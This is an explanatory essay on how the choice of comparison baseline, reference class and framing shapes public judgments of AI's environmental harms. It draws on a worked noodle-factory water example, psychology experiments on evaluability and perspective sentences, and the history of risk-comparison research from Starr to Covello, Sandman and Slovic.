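# How the choice of comparison baseline shapes public judgments about AI harms

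## What a comparison baseline is and what it is used to show

Public arguments about the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on comparisons. People compare the water used by data centres with the water used by golf courses, AI's electricity use with Bitcoin's, and the crashes of self-driving cars with those of human drivers. The second item in each pair is a baseline, which is the thing, level or situation with which someone compares a harm. Two people can start from the same correct figure and reach opposite views of it because they pick different baselines.

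A factory in a town of 30,000 people makes instant noodles. This year it used 200 million litres of mains water. Four people describe that figure:

- The company's press officer divides it by the 100 million packs the factory made and gets 2 litres a pack, about a third of a toilet flush.
- A councillor divides it by the town's yearly supply, 2 billion litres, and gets 10 percent.
- A reporter looks up last year's figure, 160 million litres, and writes that the factory's water use has jumped by a quarter.
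- The factory manager points to the farms around the town, which pump 8 billion litres a year for irrigation, forty times as much as the factory uses.

All four calculations are correct. But someone who hears only the press officer or the manager will probably wonder why anyone is complaining, while someone who hears only the councillor or the reporter will want to know what the council plans to do about the problem.

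### The choices inside a comparison

The most visible choice is the comparison object, the thing being compared against. The manager picked farms. An opponent could have picked the town's car washes, which use 5 million litres a year, and the factory would then have been the one using forty times as much. The farms have another drawback: they pump from the river, while the factory and the town's households share a reservoir, so the reservoir would be no fuller if every farm stopped irrigating.

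A less visible choice is the system boundary, which determines the parts of an activity an analyst counts. Discussing the life cycle of fuels, the National Academies note that an analyst may follow a single way of producing a fuel or include every sector linked to it. The factory's 200 million litres covers only the water that passes through its meter. If growing the wheat takes another 100 litres a pack, the noodles account for 10.2 billion litres, more than the farms use. And if some of those farms grow the wheat, the manager has been comparing the factory with part of its own supply chain.

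Scale is the size of the unit at which someone states the harm, such as one use, one town or the world. The press officer states the factory's water use per pack, a scale at which almost any industrial process looks harmless. As a share of the world's fresh water, the factory's use is close to zero. The reservoir serves a town, so neither figure shows whether it will run low.

The choice of period also affects the comparison. The factory's water use did rise by a quarter from last year, as the reporter said, but a strike had closed the factory for ten weeks of that year. Two years ago it used 200 million litres, the same as this year. A different period can also make its use look worse. The factory uses about 17 million litres a month, which is a fifth of the 84 million litres the reservoir can spare for the whole town in a dry August.

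Unlike these baselines, which exist or once existed, a counterfactual is what would have happened without the thing being judged, so nobody can observe it. Governments still ask their analysts to use one. The 2023 version of *Circular A-4*, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance for US federal regulation, defined a "no-action baseline" as a reasonable forecast of how the world would look without the regulation. If a harm is likely to get worse without the regulation, the baseline has to include that worsening. The Trump administration rescinded this version in January 2025 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*), but a side-by-side reading by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) found a no-action baseline in the 2003 edition too.

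The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending and regulation, calls its baseline "business as usual". It warns that this does not mean doing nothing, since people and organisations keep pursuing their own aims whether or not the government acts. It separates deadweight, the outcomes that would have happened anyway, from additionality, the outcomes that the intervention produces.

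The difference can be large. Suppose the council wants to cap the factory at 150 million litres a year. Measured against this year's use, the cap saves 50 million litres. If orders are growing and the factory would otherwise use 260 million litres next year, the cap saves 110 million. If the company has already ordered recycling equipment that will cut its use to 160 million, the cap saves 10 million, and the other 40 million is deadweight. An official who wants the cap has a motive to believe the growth forecast. The *Green Book* warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look better than it is, and underestimating them makes it look worse. OMB added a rule that analysts may weigh benefits against costs only when both are measured from the same baseline. Under that rule, the council cannot claim 110 million litres of savings against next year's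 forecast and then count only the company's cost of cutting back from this year's level.

Confusing average and marginal effects causes a different kind of problem. An average effect is the total divided by the number of units, and a marginal effect is the change that one more unit causes. The factory uses an average of 2 litres of water per pack, but most of its water goes to washing the production line every night, regardless of how many packs it made that day. Making one more pack takes only half a litre, so a shopper who gives up a pack to save water saves at most half a litre.

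The factory's share of the electricity used to supply water can also be smaller than the amount that closing it would save. Suppose the reservoir provides the first 1.9 billion litres of the town's supply, at 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity per thousand litres, and a desalination plant provides the last 100 million litres, at 4 kilowatt-hours per thousand. The town's average is then 0.39 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, and the factory's share, based on the water it uses, is 78,000 kilowatt-hours a year. But if the factory closed, the town could switch off the desalination plant and draw less from the reservoir, which would save 420,000 kilowatt-hours a year, more than five times the factory's share.

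Both numbers are right because they measure different things. *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Ekvall, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of study that add up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. An attributional study uses averages to estimate what share of the world's environmental burden belongs to the product. A consequential study estimates how making and using the product changes that burden, ideally with marginal data. If the change is big enough to alter the marginal rate along the way, as closing the factory would be, the study needs the effect of the whole change, which Ekvall calls incremental data. Multiplying the factory's water use by the desalination plant's rate would give 800,000 kilowatt-hours, more than the town's whole water system uses.

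The choice of question also changes the system boundary. Ekvall gives the example of a Swedish plant that produces both electricity and heat for homes. An attributional study of the heat divides the plant's emissions between the two products. A consequential study counts all the plant's emissions, then subtracts those avoided at other power stations because the plant's electricity displaces theirs. Ekvall considers the consequential approach more accurate but acknowledges that the attributional one has other advantages. An average also depends on what it covers, which for electricity might be one supplier's wind farms, a country, or a grid that crosses several borders.

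### Size, acceptability and priority

People use comparisons to support three different claims: that a harm is large or small, that it is or is not acceptable, and that it does or does not deserve attention before other harms. The councillor's 10 percent is evidence about size, but judging whether the harm is acceptable takes other facts, as well as values. If the reservoir overflows every spring, hardly anyone goes short because of the factory. But if the town rations water every August, the same 10 percent leaves residents with less for their homes and gardens, and it also matters whether they had a say and what they get in return. Even a tiny share can be unacceptable. If the factory took a thousandth of the town's water by secretly tapping a neighbour's well, few people would excuse it just because the farms use more.

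A harm can match the baseline and still be unacceptable. The UK government says that business as usual may be "completely unacceptable" for some proposals, but still requires analysts to carry it forward as the benchmark. Analysts use the benchmark to measure change, and doing so does not imply that business as usual is acceptable.

Priority depends on what people can do about a harm and at what cost. The town's leaking pipes might lose 400 million litres a year, twice what the factory uses. Replacing the pipes would cost £20 million and save 300 million litres a year, or about £67,000 per million litres of yearly saving. New rinsing valves at the factory would cost £100,000 and save 40 million litres a year, or £2,500 per million. Although the leaks are the larger harm, the council should probably start with the valves. But the *Green Book* tells officials that they cannot choose on benefit-cost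 ratios alone, because they must also consider who gains and who loses, how uncertain the estimates are, and effects that nobody can price.

A remark like the manager's about the farms is usually meant to argue that the council should go after the farms before the factory, though it sounds like a claim about size. That argument has some force if the council has one water inspector and must choose where to send her, but much less if it can deal with the factory and the farms in the same year.

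### The reference class problem

Judging whether the factory uses a lot also means deciding what kind of factory it is. At 2 litres a pack, it is wasteful for a noodle factory if its rivals use 1.2 litres, but frugal for a food factory if most use 5 litres for a product of that weight. The group someone assigns a case to in order to judge its size or probability is called its reference class. Philosophers of probability have argued since the nineteenth century about how to choose one.

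The English logician John Venn pointed out that any individual has countless attributes and so belongs to countless classes. Where one class sits inside another, as Englishmen do inside men in general, he thought the difficulty mild, because we can use the narrower class as long as it has enough cases to give a stable rate. Classes that only partly overlap are harder. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis), and asked whether a consumptive Englishman should go. Both statistics can be true. A sensible adviser would guess that the state of a man's lungs matters more than his birthplace, but that guess relies on medical knowledge that neither statistic contains. Venn also saw that if an insurer set its prices from both statistics, every consumptive Englishman would apply as a consumptive to get the lower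 premium. The factory manager who chooses farms as the comparison is similarly picking the class that favors him.

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the reference class problem, proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. In a passage that *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces, he asks whether to estimate a forty-year-old tuberculosis patient's chance of dying from the rate for men of forty or the rate for tuberculosis patients. By his rule, the right figure is the death rate among forty-year-olds with tuberculosis, if reliable statistics exist for that group.

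Often no records exist for the closest comparison group. Suppose a council wants to know the chance that a noodle factory will exceed its first water permit next year. The records cover 200 food factories across the country, 20 of which exceeded their permits, and 15 non-food factories in the town, 9 of which did. The noodle factory's chance is 10 percent if judged against the food factories and 60 percent if judged against the town's factories. The closest comparison would be with food factories in the town, but the records include none, so they are consistent with any rate for that group. Knowing why factories exceed their permits would help, but the counts don't show the cause. If it is the town's faulty meters, 60 percent is the better guide, and if it is the way factories process food, 10 percent is.

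Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss an older puzzle with the same structure. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them pay. Ten of those present are Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent for an attendee, 10 percent for a Scout and 33 percent for a Canadian. (These particular counts actually give the answer away. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must belong to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. With one more payer in the crowd, the puzzle returns.)

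Some philosophers think the usual verdict is too pessimistic. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable and informative estimate is often possible even when two reference classes conflict and nobody has precise figures for their overlap. Having many predictions to compare also helps. Roth and Tolbert show that when two statistical models often disagree in their predictions about thousands of people, the cases on which they disagree form a reference class of their own. An analyst can count what happened in those cases, find at least one of the models wrong about them, and correct it. This check isn't possible with a single forecast about one man or one factory.

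In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that versions of the problem affect not only theories that define probability as a frequency, but also those that treat it as a physical tendency or a rational degree of belief, unless they constrain probability too little to guide anyone's decisions. His remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. Alfred has one chance of having sneaked in given that he attended and another given that he is a Scout, and the two do not contradict each other. Hájek conceded that a person who has to act still needs to know which condition to act on.

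Statements about size work in much the same way. "A tenth of the town's supply" and "a fortieth of what the farms pump" are both complete and can both be true of the same amount of water, while "a lot of water" is incomplete because it leaves out the comparison. A council worried about the reservoir has good reason to start from the town's supply, because the factory shares that water with the rest of the town.

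## How a comparison changes what people make of a number

Someone told only that a factory uses 200 million litres of water a year will probably have no idea whether that is a lot. Psychologists use the word evaluability for how easily a person can tell whether a number is large or small without a comparison. Most numbers in arguments about AI are hard to evaluate, so whoever supplies the baseline has a good deal of influence.

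### Numbers that are hard to judge alone

The standard example involves two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looks like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Christopher Hsee, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, asked people to imagine they were studying music and to say what they would pay. People who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. But when each person saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary offered more than those who saw the larger.

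In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) explain the reversal by how easy each feature is to judge. A torn cover is obviously a defect, but hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is many for a music dictionary. The number therefore barely affects what people would pay until they see another dictionary with twice as many.

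The same thing could happen with factories. Suppose one noodle factory uses 200 million litres of water a year and smells of onions, while another uses 400 million litres and has no smell. People who read about only one factory will probably object more if it is the one that smells. If they read about both, the difference in water use starts to matter.

People can understand a unit and still not know whether an amount is large or small. Hsee and colleagues describe a traveller who learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night in a country whose prices she doesn't know. She knows what a dollar is but can't tell whether the price is good. Similarly, anyone who buys milk can picture a litre, but few people know how much water a town, farm or factory uses in a year. Watt-hours are harder to judge because most people can't picture the unit either, and the figures for AI range from a fraction of a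 watt-hour for a short chatbot query to many terawatt-hours (trillions of watt-hours) for a year of worldwide use. Even the difference between a million and a billion is hard to grasp. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* illustrates it with time: a million seconds is nearly 12 days, and a billion is almost 32 years.

How much context helps depends on what kind it is. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one of four scores. Some students learned nothing about how other people had done, some learned that the average was 1,250, and the rest learned that the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400. Their average ratings, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good), were:

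| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no context rated the four scores so similarly that the differences could have been due to chance. Students who knew the average sorted the scores into two groups, above and below it, but didn't reliably distinguish 1,300 from 1,400 or 1,100 from 1,200. Only students who knew the range gave each score a clearly different rating.

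Many public comparisons about AI resemble the middle row. They use one reference point, such as a country's electricity use, and a reader who knows nothing else can tell whether AI is above or below it but has little sense of how much the difference matters. She learns more from a ratio, such as "forty times as much as the town's car washes", but still can't tell from it whether car washes are a sensible baseline.

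Context can also make an attractive option look poor. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students said what they would pay for multi-disc CD players. One player held 20 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.01 percent, and the other held 5 discs and had a rating of 0.003 percent. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Those who saw only the 20-disc player offered $256 on average, and those who saw only the 5-disc player offered $212. Hsee also told some students that most players on the market had ratings between 0.002 and 0.012 percent. With this range, students who saw only the 20-disc player offered $177 on average, nearly a third less than those without it, because they could see that its sound was close to the worst available. Those who saw only the 5-disc player offered $222.

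### Perspective sentences

If readers can't judge a number alone, a writer can add a perspective sentence, which restates the number using a more familiar one. For example, a newspaper reported that Americans owned almost 300 million firearms, and the addition readers rated most helpful was that this is about one for every person in the country.

In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) had online workers write sentences that used comparisons to explain numbers in news articles, then tested the sentences in three randomised online experiments with over 3,200 people. The sentences substantially improved people's ability to recall numbers they had read, estimate numbers they hadn't read, and notice when the researchers had altered a number.

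Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, tested which comparisons work best in experiments with over 1,000 people and found benefits that lasted six weeks. Familiarity mattered more than precision. According to Microsoft, where Hofman and Goldstein work, Americans grasp the area of Pakistan better as twice California than as five times Georgia, although the Georgia comparison is more accurate. The researchers tried several methods of choosing the comparison, and all of them led to more accurate estimates than giving no comparison, according to Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*.

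Other attempts have had less clear results. Nguyen and colleagues describe a tool built by Jessica Hullman and colleagues that restates weights and lengths in terms of everyday objects. Readers found it helpful, but it didn't reliably make their estimates more accurate, perhaps because the comparisons took effort to interpret. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) summarise the same work more favourably in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, reporting that it improved comprehension.

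Restating a number can have modest effects on both what people remember and what they decide. In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) showed 401 people the costs of eight government programmes, either as national totals or as dollars per head. They then paid participants for ranking the programmes correctly from memory. Guessing would put about 14 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order. People who had seen national totals got 17.9 pairs right on average, compared with 19.2 for those who had seen costs per head. In another experiment, 399 people chose which of two programmes to fund. They picked the cheaper one 63 percent of the time when they saw totals and 69 percent when they saw costs per head.

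The new unit doesn't have to be familiar. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues repeated the ranking experiment with a unit they had invented, the "capitol dome", equal to $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. People who saw amounts in capitol domes got 19.9 pairs right, compared with 18.3 for people who saw dollar totals. The researchers conclude that small numbers are easier to tell apart than large ones.

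Rounding also helps people remember numbers. Nguyen and colleagues gave 1,300 people news stories with either exact or rounded numbers. Those who saw the rounded versions were over 20 percentage points more likely to recall a figure within 10 percent of the exact one, which they had never seen. So when "twice the size of California" helps someone remember an area, part of the benefit may come from the rounding rather than the comparison.

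These experiments measure recall, estimation, error-spotting and the ability to tell a cheap programme from an expensive one, but not whether the comparison is fair. Describing 300 million guns as one per person makes the total easy to remember. But most Americans own no gun, so a reader who pictures everybody with one will misunderstand how ownership is distributed, even if they remember the total correctly.

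It is harder to judge whether a comparison is fair when several correct ones give different impressions. Cao and colleagues built three systems that generate perspective sentences for sums of money, and tested them on a sentence about a $100 million cut in the US military budget. The systems described the money as about 30 cents per American, the cost of a high-end private jet, and 0.01 percent of the military budget. Someone who thinks the cut is trivial could use the first or the third, and someone who thinks it is serious money could use the jet. To compare the systems, the researchers asked people to act as editors who wanted to make news articles more readable. That is a reasonable test of a writing aid, but a readable comparison can still mislead. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, a review of research on presenting numbers, recommends giving them "affective meaning",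 or helping people feel how good or bad they are, which is advice a lobbyist could also follow.

### Bias or reasonable inference

Changing the comparison can also change what policies people support. The richest tenth of Americans hold about three times as much wealth as everyone else put together. Since everyone else is nine times as numerous, the average person in the richest tenth holds about 27 times as much as the average person outside it. The two statements contain the same information, but in an experiment reported in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, people who saw the averages supported redistribution significantly more than people who saw the totals.

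This looks like a bias, because the facts haven't changed and so a person's opinion of them shouldn't either. Presumably, most people who saw "three times" reacted to that ratio and didn't multiply by nine.

Some effects of this kind have a more charitable explanation, which psychologists worked out by studying bets. In 2002 Paul Slovic and colleagues reported that people rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9, and otherwise nothing, at an average of 9.4 out of 20 for attractiveness. Other people gave the bet 14.9 when they would also lose 5 cents if they didn't win, even though this made it strictly worse. Slovic attributed the difference to evaluability, or how easily people can judge a value. He argued that $9 is hard to judge alone but feels like a good prize beside a 5-cent loss.

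McKenzie and Sher (2016) argue in *Gamble Evaluation and Evoked Reference Sets* that people were judging the whole bet against other bets it brought to mind. They call these other bets an evoked reference set. A bet with no possible loss makes people think of other bets without losses, where winning nothing is the worst outcome. A bet with a possible loss makes them think of other bets with losses, and 5 cents is about as small as a loss can be.

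If that is right, changing one word should change the ratings. McKenzie and Sher asked 308 students to rate one of three versions of a bet from 1 to 20. Students rated the version with a chance to "win $0.00" at 8.1, the version with a 5-cent loss at 10.9, and the version with a chance to "lose $0.00" at 14.1, even though the first and last are the same bet. The researchers then tested a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of *losing* $9. On Slovic's account, adding a 5-cent loss should make the $9 loss feel worse, but students rated the bet higher with the extra loss (−2.4 on a scale from −10 to 10) than without it (−6.5).

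It can be reasonable for the wording of a bet to affect how someone rates it. A person who has to rate a bet from 1 to 20 must first decide what would deserve a 20, and the experimenter hasn't told her. The wording is one of her few clues, and a good one. McKenzie and Sher had students read a table of 12 bets and describe one of them to a friend. When the other bets mostly had only gains, 64 percent described the $0 outcome of the bet they were describing as a chance to "win" nothing. When the others had losses, only 24 percent did. So a listener who hears "win" can reasonably guess that the other bets mostly have only gains.

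The defence is weaker when people make a choice. Someone deciding between the bet and $2 in cash has no scale to interpret, so it shouldn't matter which other bets come to mind, but in McKenzie and Sher's experiments it sometimes did. In one, 33 percent took the "win $0.00" bet over the cash, while 59 percent took the identical "lose $0.00" bet. A later experiment with 249 students found no reliable difference, but the last and largest, with 496, found one. McKenzie and Sher think an effect on choices is hard to justify.

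Much the same reasoning applies to public numbers. A newspaper reader who wants to know whether a data centre uses "a lot" of water needs some idea of what is normal. If the reporter compares it with a town, she can reasonably take that as a hint that data centres and towns use water on a similar scale. A councillor voting on whether to charge the data centre a particular fee has less reason to be swayed by the comparison. Her vote shouldn't change just because the reporter swapped the town for a golf course and left every other fact the same.

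Hsee and colleagues cite an experiment by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron, who found that information about the range of possible values changed people's judgments only when the things they were judging were unfamiliar. A hydrologist who already knows how much water towns and data centres use learns nothing from a comparison between them, so if it changes her opinion, bias is the better explanation.

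For everyone else, the reliability of the hint depends on the motives of the person who gives it. McKenzie and Sher's students were choosing words to help a friend. A press officer who tries twenty baselines and publishes the most flattering one exploits the same inference, and readers who trust him are reasoning sensibly from bad evidence. Telling them to think harder probably won't help much, because they would need to know about the other nineteen baselines.

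### An experiment on AI's electricity use

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how Americans respond to claims about AI and the environment, including the common comparison with whole countries. They recruited a representative sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed answers from 2,142 people after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check. A control group read nothing about AI. The others read a negative or positive text that cited either a scientific source or a news article.

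People in the negative groups read that putting AI into every Google search would take 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland uses. They also read that AI worldwide might come to need 85 to 134 terawatt-hours, about as much as the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden uses. The figures came from a 2023 article by Alex de Vries. People in the positive groups read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by 40 percent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power.

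Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. Asked whether AI would affect the environment badly or well, the control group averaged 8.5, which is mildly optimistic. The negative text lowered that by 29.4 points and the positive text raised it by 20.5. The other effects were smaller:

| What people rated | Effect of negative text | Effect of positive text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
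| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | +5.4 | (−4.2) |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | −6.3 | +15.4 |
| I will use chatbots more in the next six months | −9.3 | (−0.6) |
| I am likely to buy a chatbot subscription | (−4.1) | +8.0 |
| I would prefer an AI-enabled thermostat | (+2.3) | +11.2 |
| AI will be good for humanity | −10.5 | (+1.8) |
| AI will be good for my life | −5.7 | (+3.3) |
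| AI will be good for my work | −5.7 | (−2.3) |

Brackets mark effects that were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Some of the others only just reached significance. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of the regulation effect, so they used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. A two-sided test would have given about 0.054, slightly over the usual threshold. The negative text's effects on subsidies, life and work are no longer significant without control variables such as age and previous use of AI.

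The negative text lowered environmental optimism by a similar amount whether it cited a scientist (28.4 points) or a news article (30.4 points). Both texts also left people feeling slightly less informed about AI and the environment, by about 4 to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people hadn't previously tried to reconcile AI's energy use with the energy it might save.

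A fall of 29 points is large, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to the comparison with countries. People who read about Ireland also read that concerns were growing, that AI's energy use was significant and that it posed a serious challenge for efforts to limit climate change. The control group read none of this. The same paragraph without any countries might have produced almost as large a fall.

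Comparing the negative groups with the positive groups doesn't help, because the two texts had different subjects. The positive text was mostly about buildings and had its own baseline, the energy buildings would use without AI. Brodeur and colleagues think this difference in subject may explain why only the negative text affected people's views of AI in general. The difference also makes it risky to conclude from the 29 and the 20 that bad news about AI is more persuasive than good news.

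The researchers asked whether AI's effect on the environment would be good or bad, but not how much electricity people thought AI used, so the answers don't show whether the country comparison made the amount seem larger. Also, all the answers in the table are ratings on scales whose ends the researchers described only in general terms. Someone who has just been thinking about national electricity supplies may mean something different by −50 than someone who has been thinking about the chatbot on her phone.

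A researcher could isolate the effect of the baseline by giving everyone the same neutral paragraph, including the figure of 29.2 terawatt-hours, and changing only the comparison. One group would read that this is as much electricity as Ireland uses, another that it is about 0.1% of the world's electricity, and a third would read no comparison. The wealth experiment came close to this design because it gave both groups the same facts.

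Abel and Kalra registered a trial, *Perceptions of AI and the Environment*, in March 2026. They planned to divide 1,400 Americans into three equal groups. One would read about local harms, such as reports of water shortages due to data centres, another would read how much energy AI uses for different tasks, and the third would be a control group. They had posted no results to the trial registry by June 2026. Since the two texts differ in subject and scale, and probably in tone, this trial can't isolate the effect of the baseline either. But Abel and Kalra also planned to measure how much participants used AI in a task during the experiment, which would show whether the information changed their behaviour as well as their ratings.

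## What happened when risk comparisons were tested

Engineers were comparing the risks of nuclear power stations and chemical plants with those of cars and cigarettes before anyone compared data centres with golf courses. A risk comparison sets the size of one risk beside that of another, and the person making it usually hopes listeners will accept the first because they already live with the second. Researchers have argued about that reasoning since 1969, and several have tested how people respond to it.

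### Starr's argument from accepted risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that society had already found acceptable balances between benefits and accidental deaths through "trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". An analyst deciding how much risk a technology may carry could therefore use the number of deaths people tolerate from existing activities as a standard. This method, called revealed preferences, infers what people want from what they have done, not from what they say.

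Starr estimated the risks and benefits of several activities and thought he saw three patterns. People seemed willing to accept risks about 1,000 times as large from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones. They seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. And the acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

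In a 1970 Washington Post column, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg attacked Starr's use of deaths from conventional electricity as a baseline for nuclear risk. Starr counted four such deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, took this as the rate society had accepted in return for power, and applied it to nuclear plants. If a nuclear accident caused 10 fatal cancers among a million people, a plant could have one such accident every two and a half years without exceeding that rate. Lederberg objected that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and that the count left out fetal injuries and genetic mutations. He also pointed out that he could protect himself from electrocution by paying for safe wiring and looking after his appliances, but would have to emigrate to protect himself from a nuclear accident, and wasn't sure where he could go.

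Starr's numbers also held up poorly when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed his data in *Revealed Preferences*. The cube law came partly from data on miners, whose wages rose with their accident rates. But a miner would earn a wage even in a perfectly safe pit, so only the pay above that wage can be compensation for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, the cube law disappeared and risk rose roughly in a straight line with the remaining pay.

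The other evidence was Starr's chart of the risks and benefits of activities. For voluntary activities, the best fit had risk rising with the 1.8 power of benefit, not the third power. For involuntary activities, Starr had only four points, and he had placed one, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit figure. Without that point, the best fit was about the sixth power, which would allow 64 times the risk for twice the benefit. The voluntary and involuntary lines also crossed, so no single ratio, such as 1,000, separated them.

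The benefit figures were just as unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the entire output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries came to about $100 per American. Under a cube law, that tenfold difference in benefit would change the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000. They acknowledged that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results, but they worried that other people were treating the results as laws of human behaviour.

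### Asking people which risks they accept

Even with perfect data, Starr's method would work only if people accept the risks they live with. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978) by surveying 76 people in Oregon, recruited through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. Some participants rated the risk of dying from each of 30 activities and technologies, and others rated the benefits. Everyone then judged whether each risk was too high, about right, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor.

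If society had already found acceptable balances between risk and benefit, most of the answers should have been "about right", but only 40 percent were. Participants judged that the activity should be safer in half of their answers and that it could be riskier in 10 percent. The results gave Starr some support on another point. After the researchers adjusted each risk to the level people would accept, activities with larger benefits tended to have larger acceptable risks, though the correlations were modest (0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups).

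Fischhoff and colleagues also had people rate each activity on nine qualities, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new or familiar, whether it kills many people at once, and whether people dread it. The ratings overlapped so much that two underlying dimensions, how dreadful a risk seems and how poorly people understand it, captured most of the variation.

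Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans in 2013. Their average ratings for four of the 30 items were:

| | Involuntary (1–7) | Controllable (1–7) | Familiar (1–7) | Kills many at once (1–7) | Dreaded (1–7) | Perceived risk (least risky item = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 56 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 50 |
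| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 34 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 64 |

Participants rated nuclear power as a greater risk than cars, even though cars kill and injure far more people. Comparing the two by deaths alone leaves out most of the information in the table.

People ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as 35 years earlier (the rank correlation was 0.83, and 0.91 for benefits), and the same two dimensions appeared. But larger benefits no longer went with larger acceptable risks, and participants now judged the risk about right in two-thirds of their answers. Many of the activities had become safer since 1978, which may explain part of that shift, but the two studies also surveyed different kinds of people. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, yet the average participant wanted little or no reduction in it.

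It is also unclear how much each quality matters. In 1978, whether a risk was voluntary had almost no correlation with how large people thought it was. In 2013, when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other qualities constant, involuntary risks did seem larger, but so did controllable ones, the reverse of what most accounts would predict. These estimates are fragile because they rely on 30 activities and nine overlapping qualities.

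A firmer finding is that experts and laypeople mean different things by "risk". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that experts' ratings of a technology's risk mostly follow the number of deaths it causes each year. Laypeople can estimate yearly deaths reasonably well when asked, but their risk ratings also depend on whether the technology could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. When an engineer answers a worried resident with a death rate, the resident may already have a reasonable idea of that rate and be worried about something else.

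Fischhoff (1995) looked back on two decades of such work in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* and listed eight stages that organisations go through as they learn to talk about risk. In the fourth, organisations believe they only have to show people similar risks that those people have accepted before. He thought it legitimate to want consistency, but said that most comparisons support few conclusions because people consider a risk together with its benefits. It can make sense to accept a large risk that brings a large benefit and refuse a tiny one that brings none.

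### A ranking of comparisons

In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual to help managers of chemical plants talk to the people who live nearby. In the part called *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, they sorted 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks, according to how well they expected the public to receive them:

| Rank | What the manager compares the risk with | Example |
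|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | The same risk at another time, an official standard, or other estimates of the same risk | The risk is 40 percent lower than before we installed scrubbers |
| 2 | The risk of not acting, the risks of alternative solutions, or the same risk in other places | Our problem is a fifth as serious as Denver's |
| 3 | The peak risk, or the risk of the same harm from all sources | Our emissions would raise the town's expected lung cancers from 500 to 500.15 a year |
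| 4 | Costs, benefits, workers' exposure, other risks from the same plant, or other specific causes of the same disease | Our emissions cause far less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5 (worst) | Unrelated risks | Our emissions are less dangerous than your drive to this meeting |

The ranking was based on its authors' experience, not on experiments. They thought people resent a comparison when the speaker seems to be deciding for them that a risk is acceptable. A manager who compares this year's emissions with last year's is still talking about the emissions, while one who compares them with the risk of driving to the meeting appears to be telling the audience that they have no business complaining.

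Covello, Sandman and Slovic thought an audience would take that last example to mean that the emissions must be more acceptable than driving because they are less dangerous, and that anyone who drives has given up the right to object to them. In their manual, they reject this as "a false argument, based on a flawed premise".

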